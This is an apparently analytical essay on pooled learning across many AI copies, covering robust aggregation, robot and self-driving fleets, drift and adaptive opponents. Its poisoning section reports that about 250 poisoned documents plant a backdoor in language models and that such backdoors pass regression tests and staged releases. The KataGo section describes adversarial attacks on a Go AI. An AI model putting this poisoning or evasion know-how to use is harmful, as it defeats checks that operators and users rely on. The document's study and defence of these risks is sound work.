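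The two terms are equal when n = 1/p², which is 400 instances if 5% are bad and 10,000 if 1% are. Beyond that size, adding instances can at most halve the error. Gathering four times as many examples per instance would still halve both terms. The limit also disappears if the number of bad contributors stays fixed as n grows, because p then falls. That may be true of an attacker with a few accounts, but if a sensor fails in one robot out of a hundred, the number of bad contributors grows with n.

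### Honest contributors who look like attackers

This rate assumes that all instances get their examples from the same source. When they don't, an honest contribution may look as strange as a hostile one. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give the example of workers that alternately hold +1 and −1. The true average is about 0, but Krum and the median return +1 or −1, because no single worker is typical of the group.

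They then trained networks on handwritten digits, giving different workers different digits. In the test without attackers, some digits were much rarer than others. In the test with attackers, all digits were equally common, but five of the 25 workers sent exact copies of one honest worker's updates. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all contributions. Clipping shortens any contribution that lies too far from a reference point, so an unusual contribution still has some influence. "In pairs" means that the server averaged random pairs of contributions before applying the method. The figures show accuracy in percent.

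| Method | No attackers | No attackers, in pairs | Copying attack | Copying attack, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

Without attackers, Krum and the two medians did worse than the plain average because the models trained with them learned to recognize only the two or three most common digits. The copying attack gave some workers' data too much weight, and a server cannot tell the copies from honest work. Averaging contributions in pairs makes them more alike, but a bad contribution also corrupts the one it is averaged with, so the share of bad contributions can double.

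Karimireddy and colleagues proved that such differences can leave an error that no amount of training removes, unless the network is large enough to fit every honest worker's data. As the network comes to fit that data, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so hostile ones stand out. Large networks may often meet this condition, but not if two warehouses need opposite settings and the network can't tell them apart.

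Differences between workers also lower the share of bad contributors that any method can tolerate. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) puts the limit at 1/(2 + B²), where B measures how fast the honest gradients' disagreement grows with the size of their average. The limit falls from a half when B is 0 to a sixth when B is 2. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that plain averaging can do better than the robust methods when the only fault is wrong labels and the workers' data differ enough.

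In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) tested these methods on medical data from groups of four to six hospitals or regions. Methods that counted every contributor equally gave the least influence to the one with the most unusual updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease data, but it tended to be one of the larger contributors in the cancer and skin-image data.

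One skin clinic held 53.4% of the training images. When it acted as the attacker, the loss of its honest data lowered accuracy by 7.5 to 10.4 percentage points, and its false updates lowered it by only another 2.3 to 3.8 points. When contributors were weighted by their amount of data, the clinic's false updates lowered accuracy by 16.1 to 25.1 points, because the value from a contributor with more than half the data determines the weighted median. A collective that weights its instances by experience, as federated averaging does, could face the same problem if one site supplies most of the experience.

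A trusted set of examples helps separate unusual contributions from hostile ones. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied training that deliberately gives more influence to participants with high errors. Their server computes reference updates from 20 trusted examples per category and rejects contributions that no mixture of these updates could explain. With four attackers and ten honest participants in each round, it wrongly rejected at most 9.7% of the honest high-error contributions. Under the worst attack, the method's accuracy was 3.9 to 30.1 points higher than the best alternative's. Without attackers, it was 1.2 to 2.6 points lower than the best alternative's on three of four benchmarks. However, trusted examples can help verify only contributions from the kinds of situation they cover.

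Losing unusual lessons to these checks is a serious drawback for a growing collective, because rare situations make up most of what it has left to learn. The collective could hold back an unusual lesson until a second instance reports the same thing, but for an event that a fleet of 10,000 cars meets once a year, that would take another year on average.

### Poisoned data that clean data do not dilute

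Robust aggregation limits how far a minority can move the overall result, but an attacker may want something narrower, such as a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text this takes in language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

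When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share. *SilentCall* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that use tools, though the attack needed more examples.

Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that backdoors survived this training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and were stronger in the larger model.

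Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the general loss of quality from corrupted text grows roughly as a power of that text's share of the data, so adding clean text reduces the loss. A backdoor is harder to dilute because ordinary text rarely contains the trigger, so training on that text does little to remove the model's response to it. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, also argue on theoretical grounds that networks that learn their own features can pick up a faint trigger from a very small share of the data.

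If a fixed number of bad records is enough to plant a backdoor, checking has to become more accurate as the collective grows. Suppose the number is 250 and each instance contributes 1,000 records. A collective of 1,000 instances must keep bad records below 0.025% of the pool, and one of a million must keep them below 0.000025%. No one has shown that the same number applies to records of work, and a backdoor that triggers complex actions may need more. But in a larger collective, more copies would run the backdoor, and the attacker would not necessarily need more effort to plant it.

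### Testing the result before every copy runs it

Screening contributions also fails when most of them share the same error. Comparing users' records with one another would not have exposed the flawed rewards behind Composer's broken tool calls. Engineers therefore need to test the updated model as well.

A *regression test* gives the new version tasks that the old one could do. If the new version passes T independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in T such tasks. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests, regardless of how many copies will run the new version. But at the same failure rate, a million copies produce a thousand times as many failures as 1,000 copies. If the owner wants to limit the total number of failures, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to the number of copies.

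A *staged release* gives the new version to a small share of instances first, and a larger collective finds faults sooner this way. Suppose each instance does 100 tasks a day, the new version spoils 1 task in 10,000, and 1% of instances receive it first. With 10,000 instances, it takes about three days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure. With a million, it takes about 43 minutes. In both cases the new version spoils about three tasks in that time. If every instance received it at once, it would spoil 100 tasks a day in the smaller collective and 10,000 in the larger.

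This works only if someone recognises the failures. A bookkeeping error may not be noticed until the end of the month, however large the trial is. Backdoors are even harder to catch. The poisoned models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* performed as well as clean ones on ordinary inputs, so they would pass a regression test and probably a staged release.

If a fault gets through, engineers can roll back to older weights. That stops the faulty behaviour in every copy, but it doesn't undo what the copies have already done. If a new version is released every five hours, Composer's fastest pace, and engineers find a fault after three days, about 14 newer versions have been built on the faulty one. They can restore the last sound version and lose the good lessons from those three days, or keep the old records and train again without the bad ones.

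Testing also slows learning. If every version of Cursor's Tab model needed a one-day trial before the next could start, the company could make one update a day instead of 16. It could train the next version during the trial, but it would be building on weights that might turn out to be faulty.

### Which checks cost more as the collective grows

The cost of testing a release is mostly fixed, so a larger collective can afford to release more often. Suppose testing a release costs R, and each instance's daily cost from avoidable errors rises by v for every day that improvements wait. With T days between releases, the daily cost for a collective of n instances is R/T + nvT/2, which is lowest when T = √(2R/(nv)). The table uses R = $10,000 and v = 2 cents.

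| Instances (n) | Best time between releases | Daily cost per instance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 days | $2.00 |
| 10,000 | 10 days | $0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 day | $0.02 |

The cost per instance falls with the square root of n until the best interval becomes shorter than the time that training and trials take.

Checking individual contributions takes some computation for each instance checked. The amount per instance stays about constant with the median, the trimmed mean or clipping, but with Krum it grows in proportion to the number of instances. The server can keep the total from growing with the collective by checking a random sample of fixed size in each round. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) reports that enlarging the sample beyond a certain size brings little further improvement. Comparing every pair in a sample of 100 takes 4,950 comparisons, whatever the size of the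 collective.

The sample must not be too small, though. If 10% of instances are bad, a random sample of ten will contain more than three bad ones, the most Krum can tolerate, in about one round out of 78. Training takes thousands of rounds, so this would happen repeatedly. With a sample of 100, Krum can tolerate up to 48 bad instances, and the sample would practically never contain more than that.

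Human judgement is usually the most expensive check. If people review every record, as they judged every attempt in the T-shirt-folding fleet, their work grows in proportion to the number of instances. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 records takes the same amount of work however large the pool is, and is almost certain to find a fault that affects 1% of records. But if 250 of a billion records are poisoned, the chance that the sample contains even one of them is about 1 in 4,000.

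## What robot and vehicle fleets show

Robot fleets provide the most direct evidence on whether adding instances makes each one better. *Learning from Fleet Experience* compared fleets of different sizes trained on the same tasks. Every robot got the same amount of practice time, so a fleet of 96 gathered about six times as much experience as a fleet of 16. Car fleets are far larger, but their owners publish mileage totals and crash rates instead of comparisons between fleet sizes, so it is hard to tell how much of a car's skill comes from the fleet's experience.

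### Packing phones with 4 to 96 robots

To pack a phone, a robot had to place a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and the phone itself in a box and close the lid. The ten steps took two to three minutes, and the robot failed if it skipped a step or did steps out of order. People had already trained a starting policy with demonstrations and corrections. Each fleet then practised from that policy, with the same training time and the same kind of test as for the T-shirts.

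| Robots in the fleet | Successes in 120 trials | Success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 95 | 79.2% | 71.1–85.5% |
| 4 | 61 | 50.8% | 42.0–59.6% |
| 8 | 85 | 70.8% | 62.2–78.2% |
| 16 | 104 | 86.7% | 79.4–91.6% |
| 32 | 111 | 92.5% | 86.4–96.0% |
| 64 | 114 | 95.0% | 89.5–97.7% |
| 96 | 118 | 98.3% | 94.1–99.5% |

The intervals for 16 and 96 robots do not overlap, so luck in the trials probably doesn't explain the gain. The change from 32 to 64 robots, or from 64 to 96, could be chance because those intervals overlap. The intervals also don't account for luck in training, because each row comes from a single training run.

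The eightfold drop in failures between 16 and 96 robots would give a scaling exponent α of about 1.2, but two failures are too few to estimate it precisely. If the true failure rate with 96 robots was at the top of its interval, 5.9%, α would be about 0.46, close to the value for driving data. Measuring the benefit of a still larger fleet would take many more trials, about 1,800 per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 98.3% to 99.3%.

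Small fleets made the policy worse. With four robots, success fell by 28 percentage points from the starting policy, far more than chance would explain. The fall with eight robots was smaller, and its interval overlaps that of the starting policy. The same thing happened on the other four tasks:

| Task | Starting policy | Smallest fleet | Largest fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3% | 96.7% (4 robots) | 99.2% (16 robots) |
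| Folding T-shirts | 85.8% | 83.3% (4 robots) | 98.3% (16 robots) |
| Charging a phone | 60.0% | 40.0% (2 robots) | 97.5% (16 robots) |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7% | 75.0% (8 robots) | 93.3% (32 robots) |
| Packing a phone | 79.2% | 50.8% (4 robots) | 98.3% (96 robots) |

On every task, the smallest fleet ended up performing worse than the policy it started with, although only the drops in charging and packing are too large to be explained by chance. The researchers suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to match the different ways the policy fails. Pooling may therefore need a minimum amount of experience before it helps. That minimum depends on the task, since four robots were enough to raise phone charging to 90%.

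The gains also leveled off at different fleet sizes for different tasks. Doubling the fleet from 16 to 32 robots added one success in 120 trials at stool assembly, and doubling it from 8 to 16 added none at flower arranging.

How the fleet used its experience affected success more than how many robots gathered it. The training program normally gives extra weight to successful movements that resemble recent failures. When the researchers weighted all successes equally instead, 16 robots packed phones successfully only 64.2% of the time, well below the starting policy. The extra weighting raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points with 16 robots, while using six times as many robots raised it by 11.6.

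The experiment does not show whether the robots had to work in parallel. Sixteen robots practising for about 45 hours would gather as much experience as 96 robots in one day, but the researchers did not test whether they would perform as well.

### Where human corrections levelled off

The researchers also tested a rival method, HG-DAgger, in which people watch the robots and take control when one is about to go wrong. The network then learns to imitate the corrections. Success at phone packing rose from 1.7% with one robot to 32.5% with four and 65.0% with eight, but only to 67.5% with 16. Success at phone charging was 59.2% with both four and eight robots. Success at stool assembly stayed at 80.0% with four and eight robots, then fell to 63.3% with 16.

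The researchers say this may be because people can only watch and correct so many robots at once. The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because HG-DAgger started from a weaker policy and the researchers tested it with at most 16 robots. Corrections could also improve a policy more than the 16-robot result suggests, since combining corrections from several runs produced the 79.2% policy that the other method started from.

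The newer method needs no corrections, but people still have to judge every attempt and reset the scene. In the 96-robot run, the robots finished about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators together had to handle one about every two and a half seconds.

### What the fleet lost to coordination

In the same run, 22 robots had 30 faults, such as network interruptions, flat batteries and failed sensors. Counting faults that began together as one event gives the average of one every 22 minutes. The fleet lost 8.3 of its 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to faults.

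If the software had restarted the whole fleet after each fault, instead of only the failed robots, the share of time left for practice would have been:

share left = 1 / (1 + n × λ × t)

Here n is the number of robots, λ is the rate of fault events per robot-hour, and t is the length of a restart in hours. The run had a λ of 0.0288. Because n appears in the formula, the lost share grows with the fleet:

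| What restarts after a fault | Time lost, 96 robots | Time lost, 1,024 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Only the failed robot | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| The whole fleet, for 2 minutes | 8.4% | 49.6% |
| The whole fleet, for 5 minutes | 18.7% | 71.1% |
| The whole fleet, for 10 minutes | 31.5% | 83.1% |

The figures for 1,024 robots are projections that assume the same fault rate per robot. They also leave out faults in equipment the whole fleet shares, such as the single link between the robots and the servers that steer them. The records alone used about five of that link's 30 gigabits per second. This traffic grows in proportion to the number of robots, so a fleet several times larger would need more capacity.

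Waiting for one another would have slowed the robots much more than faults did. The researchers replayed the day's records as if every robot had to finish an attempt before the policy could change. The fleet would have completed only 33% as many attempts as it actually did, because each round would have lasted until the slowest robot finished. When the researchers shortened every pause that involved a fault to the length of an ordinary pause, the figure rose only to 42%, because robots take different amounts of time even without faults.

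Even though the robots worked independently, only 65 of the 96 were moving at any one time, not counting the lunch break. Faults caused very little of this idle time. Most of it must have come from resets and other pauses between attempts, so the largest loss of working time was one that each robot would also have had on its own.

The researchers also varied how often the fleet switched to a new policy. With 16 robots, the success rate at phone packing was 86.7% when the robots received new weights every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% for updates every 100 steps and 80.0% for updates every 1,500. They suggest that very frequent updates leave too little experience from each version, while infrequent ones keep the robots practising with old policies. They tested only three intervals, and chance could explain the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps.

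### One policy for eight jobs

In 2018, Google's QT-Opt, an early fleet-learning system, combined the practice of several robots to train one network to grasp objects using camera images. Its successor, MT-Opt, extended the approach to several tasks, and a later Google fleet sorted waste in office buildings. The grasping systems learned short movements, mostly from scratch, whereas newer fleets start from large networks already trained on many other robots' records.

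In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one such network for eight jobs at once. Four were in a grocery shop, such as restocking a freezer. The other four, making tea, juice and cocktails and packing shoes, each took three to five minutes. The study used 16 two-armed robots made by AgiBot, where most of the researchers work. The fleet practised for four hours, and every robot's records went into one pool.

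The average score across the eight jobs was 95%, but this combines two different measures. A shop task counted only if the robot finished it. For a long task, evaluators gave each step a full point, half a point or nothing, then averaged the results. A robot that completed five of six steps and always failed the last would score 83% without ever finishing the job. The table lists the two measures separately.

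| Training | Shop tasks finished | Average step score, long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations only | 84% | 68% |
| Older records of successes and failures added | 97% | 79% |
| Four hours of fleet practice added | 99% | 91% |

Fleet practice added 12 points on the long tasks but very little in the shop, where there was almost no room left for improvement. Older records had already raised the overall average from 76% to 88% before fleet practice began. People also took over from the robots when they thought a correction was necessary, so their help may account for part of the gain from fleet practice. The result shows that a fleet can improve a policy in an afternoon, but Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of robots, so it does not show that a larger fleet would improve the policy more.

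The experiment is also relevant to negative transfer. The fleet's score did not fall on any of the eight jobs during practice, even though the same network learned from all of them. It is unknown whether eight separate policies would have done better.

As with phone packing, the learning method made a large difference. The robots scored 78% on the long tasks when trained with a critic that predicted a single value for each moment of an attempt, and 91% when the critic predicted the whole range of likely outcomes. Wang and colleagues explain that a single value obscures rare successes among the many mediocre attempts around them. This matters for a fleet because its pool mixes good and bad attempts from many robots.

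### Tesla's miles and Waymo's miles

Car companies have far more experience than any robot laboratory, but the two best-known American fleets collect it in different ways. Most of Tesla's miles come from customers who use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software, which steers the car while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Waymo's taxis drive with nobody at the wheel. Tesla also runs a smaller taxi service, which began with human supervisors in its cars and now runs some cars without them.

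| Fleet | Kind of driving | Total miles | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla customers | Supervised | 10 billion | May 2026 |
| Tesla customers | Assisted, perhaps counted differently | About 17 billion | November 2026 |
| Tesla taxis | Unsupervised | 1 million | September 2026 |
| Tesla taxis | Perhaps partly supervised | 10 million | December 2026 |
| Waymo taxis | Driverless | 127 million | Up to September 2025 |
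| Waymo taxis | Driverless | 220 million | Up to March 2026 |
| Waymo taxis | Driverless | 271 million | September 2026 update |

Tesla's 10 billion miles come from Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026), and the November total comes from a company statement relayed by Sina Auto (2026). The first taxi figure is from Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). The second is from Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, which notes that Tesla had not said whether that figure included supervised trips. Waymo's three totals come from CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), Waymo (2026) and Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026).

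By spring 2026, Tesla's customers had driven about 45 times as many miles as Waymo's taxis. If avoidable errors depended only on miles driven, and fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.4 as in NVIDIA's driving data, Tesla's software would have made fewer than a quarter as many as Waymo's. But Tesla's software still needed a driver to supervise it, while Waymo ran driverless taxis in ten cities.

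Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, first said that about 6 billion miles of data would be enough for safe unsupervised driving, then raised the figure to about 10 billion in January 2026. The fleet passed 10 billion in May, but Musk had already postponed unsupervised driving in customers' cars until at least the last quarter of the year. Electrek doubts that any mileage total can show when the software is ready, because there is no clear limit to the unusual situations a car might face.

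### Why the two fleets are hard to compare

The fleets differ in more than experience, so the gap between the companies does not prove that experience is unimportant. Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo's also use radar, lidar (which measures distances with laser light) and detailed maps of the areas they serve. More miles cannot make up for a missing sensor, as the robot arm without its wrist camera showed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that cameras alone are not enough, although Waymo has an interest in saying so.

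Human supervision changes what a fleet can learn from each mile. When a Tesla driver takes over, the record shows where the software worried the driver, but not whether the car would have recovered by itself. A driverless car has to deal with the results of its own mistakes, so its records include those results. Waymo calls the attempt to turn driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*.

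Mileage totals are also a poor measure of how much useful data a company has, because they count repeated trips on the same roads in full. Waymo's total includes many such trips, since its taxis work in a limited number of cities. Tesla's customers drive in many more places, which should bring in more variety, but companies choose which recordings to upload and train on, and mileage totals don't reflect that choice.

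Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million supervised miles, compared with one per 660,000 for the average American driver. These figures don't settle the matter, because Tesla's rate measures the software and the person supervising it together. Companies and the government also count crashes differently. Tesla counts its own collisions using its cars' sensors, but estimates the national rate from a government sample of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It acknowledges that these differences could push the national figure up or down, and considers the comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct.

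Tesla's taxis looked much worse at first. Grzelewski (2026), in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*, reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. This was nearly four times the rate Tesla gives for human drivers. The count included a taxi that backed into a pole or tree at one mile per hour and a collision between a bus and a stationary taxi, so it is a better measure of how often the taxis touched something than of how dangerous they were.

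By July 2026, Tesla was reporting more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). That is too little driving to show much, because at the national rate of one major collision per 660,000 miles, an average driver would have a 56% chance of going that far without one.

Waymo has stronger evidence. It compares its taxis with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Up to March 2026, it reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer in which an airbag opened. An independent study over about 50 million miles found a smaller difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

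These figures show that the taxis drive safely, but not that they drive more safely because the fleet has grown. As a rough check, Waymo's own totals show the reduction in serious crashes rising from 90% at 127 million miles to 94% at 220 million, and Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes Than Humans* (2026) reports a further rise by September. The reduction in airbag crashes was 82% at both mileages, even though the fleet's experience had grown by 73%.

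Serious crashes are rare, so a few cases could account for the first change. The lack of change in airbag crashes is also ambiguous. Waymo had added a new city to the analysis, which may have made the driving harder. Learning also can't prevent every crash that another driver causes, so part of the remaining rate may be unavoidable.

Waymo's taxis may also share mistakes. Federal regulators were investigating numerous cases in which the taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses. If a fault in the shared driving policy caused these violations, any taxi in the fleet could repeat them until engineers correct it.

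### Does the largest fleet win?

Brett Adcock, the founder of the humanoid-robot company Figure, has claimed that whoever has the largest robot fleet will win the market. The argument for such claims is that more robots gather more experience, which improves the policy they share, and a better policy sells more robots, which gather still more experience. Competitors with smaller fleets would fall further behind.

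The phone-packing results support the start of that loop. Larger fleets produced better policies, and the smallest ones did harm, so a company with only a handful of robots may not be able to learn from them at all. The loop's later steps are weaker, because a lead in experience does not keep growing in value. Suppose one company has ten times as many robots as its rival, both started at the same time, and avoidable failures fall with an exponent of 0.4. The leader then always has 40% as many avoidable failures as the rival, but the gap that customers notice shrinks:

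| Rival's failure rate | Leader's failure rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 points |
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.6 points |
| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.06 points |

The claim is more plausible for dangerous or very long jobs than for folding shirts. A taxi passenger might pay a lot for the last 0.06 points because a rare failure can be fatal, and so might a customer whose robots do long tasks in which small errors add up. A warehouse that packs phones may not pay much for them.

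A smaller company can also catch up by letting its robots practise for longer, if extra time can make up for having fewer robots, or by using its experience better. In the phone-packing test, selecting examples well improved the performance of 16 robots by almost twice as much as adding another 80 robots did. Better methods are also easier to copy than a fleet, and those used in both robot studies have been published.

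Varied experience might be an advantage that only a large fleet has. Robots in thousands of homes and factories would encounter objects and accidents that a small fleet would take years to see. Neither robot study tested this advantage, since both measured performance on a fixed list of tasks, and all 96 robots in the larger study worked at a single site.

Car companies provide a test outside the laboratory, but the result depends on how fleet size is measured. Tesla has by far the most cars that run its driving software, but Kothari describes Waymo as the American leader in paid driverless rides and in the number of cities where it offers them. So the largest fleet does not lead the market so far if all cars count, but it does if only driverless miles count, as Adcock's claim predicts. The cause may run the other way, though, with Waymo able to put more driverless cars on the road because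 they were already safe enough to drive without supervision.

Success in this market also depends on costs that learning to drive doesn't remove. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month there, but drove nearly half of its miles without a passenger. Those miles still add to the fleet's experience, but the company has to pay for them.

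Tesla's taxi service could still strengthen the case for large fleets. It grew from about a dozen cars in June 2025 to more than 1,300 by December 2026, and it drove its first 10 million miles in about a year and a half, compared with ten years for Waymo. Billions of supervised miles may have made that possible. But Tesla also started much later, with better chips and neural networks than Waymo had in its first decade, and the published figures are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

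## Pooled learning against opponents who adapt

Old experience can lose value in two ways. The world may *drift* regardless of what the collective does, as when customers' tastes change. Or an opponent may respond to what the collective has learned, as a fraudster does once banks can recognise a scam. A larger collective copes better with drift, but when an opponent responds, the collective's size can help either the collective or the opponent.

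### How long to remember in a drifting world

Suppose n instances each estimate the same number once a day, with noise of variance σ², while the true value moves by v a day. The collective averages the estimates from the last w days, called its *window*.

1. The window holds nw records, so noise adds σ²/(nw) to the squared error.
2. The oldest records are out of date by vw, which adds up to (vw)². The total is:

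error = σ²/(nw) + (vw)²

3. A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel, at σ²/(nw²) = 2v²w, which gives:

best window = (σ²/(2nv²))^(1/3)

4. With this window, the error is about 1.89 × (σ²v/n)^(2/3).

The best window therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), and the least error falls as n^(−2/3). The table uses σ² = 1 and v = 0.001.

| Instances (n) | Best window | Records in the window | Least squared error |
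|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 days | 79 | 0.019 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 days | 7,900 | 0.00019 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 hours | 790,000 | 0.0000019 |

With drift, a thousand times as many instances still cut the squared error a hundredfold, compared with a thousandfold if nothing changed. A big collective collects so many fresh records that it can discard the old ones. The formula treats every record as if it were as old as the oldest, but a more exact version would change only the constants.

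A window half as long as the best one raises the error by 42%, and one twice as long raises it by 67%. In simulations, *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* (2018) also found that shorter windows work better under faster drift. The best window was 20 steps under fast drift and 50 under intermediate drift. The collective does not need to know the speed of drift in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) gives a method that chooses its window from the data and comes within a constant factor of the best choice. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (2015) gives one for drift whose speed keeps changing.

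Slow updates limit accuracy no matter how many instances pool their experience. If a lesson takes d days to reach them, the squared error stays above (vd)².

### Who gains when the opponent responds

The case for pooling is that all the copies can learn from one copy's defeat. If a thousand shops each have to discover a new scam, it works at least a thousand times, but it may work only a few times if they share what they learn. The case against pooling is that identical copies have identical weaknesses, so a trick that beats one beats them all. The opponent also learns something from each encounter.

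A simple model shows which effect is larger. Suppose attackers use a new trick on each instance a times a day, and the collective recognises each use as an attack with probability p. It then takes 1/(nap) days on average to notice the trick, plus u days to send every copy a fix, so the trick works for:

L = 1/(nap) + u

If attackers need S more days to find the next trick, the collective is exposed for a share L/(L + S) of the time. The table assumes that each instance meets the trick once in 100 days, that the collective recognises one use in ten, and that a fix takes a day. In the third column, attackers practise on their own copy of the system and always need 30 days to find the next trick. In the last column, they can learn only from real encounters, so they need 30,000 attempts and get one a day from each instance.

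| Instances (n) | Days a trick works | Time exposed, attackers practise privately | Time exposed, attackers learn from encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 101 | 77% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1.01 | 3% | 77% |

Growth helps the collective if it shortens L by a larger factor than it shortens S. When attackers practise privately, growth speeds up only the defence, and this benefit levels off once the day needed to send out a fix accounts for nearly all of the delay. When attackers learn from encounters, a larger collective also gives them more chances to practise, and beyond some size this outweighs the benefit of faster detection. Attackers can do better still by looking for the next trick while the last one still works. The collective is then always exposed if they find tricks faster than it fixes them.

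The number of successful attacks also depends on how fast attackers share a trick. Before the fix arrives, the trick works about 1/p + nau times across the collective. With 100,000 instances, that is 1,010 times, of which only ten come before the collective notices. If attackers share the trick and use it ten times as often, the total rises to about 10,000. That is still far fewer than the roughly one million successful attacks that 100,000 instances would suffer at the original rate if each had to learn alone.

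The best length of memory is also different here than in the drifting case. An opponent can return to an old trick as soon as the collective forgets the defence, whereas a world that drifts steadily in one direction does not return to its earlier states.

### The Go program that lost to a weak player

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than the best humans. It learns from pooled experience. Volunteers run copies that play against themselves and upload the games. According to KataGo's training site, 1,413 contributors have supplied more than 95 million training games since November 2020.

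*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo. The program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to see how it would respond to any position. This is private practice in the table's sense, and anyone who can run a copy of a system can do it.

The first attack tricked KataGo into ending the game early, while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A fixed rule about when KataGo may pass stopped the attack completely. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed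 above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

Training the ring attack took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo took 4,096 search steps per move, already well beyond human strength, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo took ten million.

The attack worked much less well on separately trained programs. Without further practice, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This suggests that identical copies are the most exposed, but separate training gave less protection than these figures imply. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the games and used the idea to beat KataGo and Leela Zero without a computer's help. Other people have since used it to beat several more programs. All of these programs shared the underlying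 weakness, even though the exact moves transferred poorly.

KataGo did not find the ring attack in millions of games, probably because copies of the same program played both sides. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) suggest that playing an equally strong opponent that reasons the same way discourages exploration. If so, adding copies that play each other would produce more games but not the kind of opponent that finds the weakness.

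### Three attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including a small share of training games that started from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. One trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, and the other used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They trained a new attacker against each defence.

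| Defence | New attacker's wins | KataGo's search steps per move |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| More ring positions, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| Positions from later attacks too, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The rates in the first four rows are lower than the original 97%, so the defences made attacks harder without stopping them. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring. A person who understands the trick would find them all about equally easy to defend against, but the networks learned each version almost separately. One attacker also found a different way to win, by making KataGo give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

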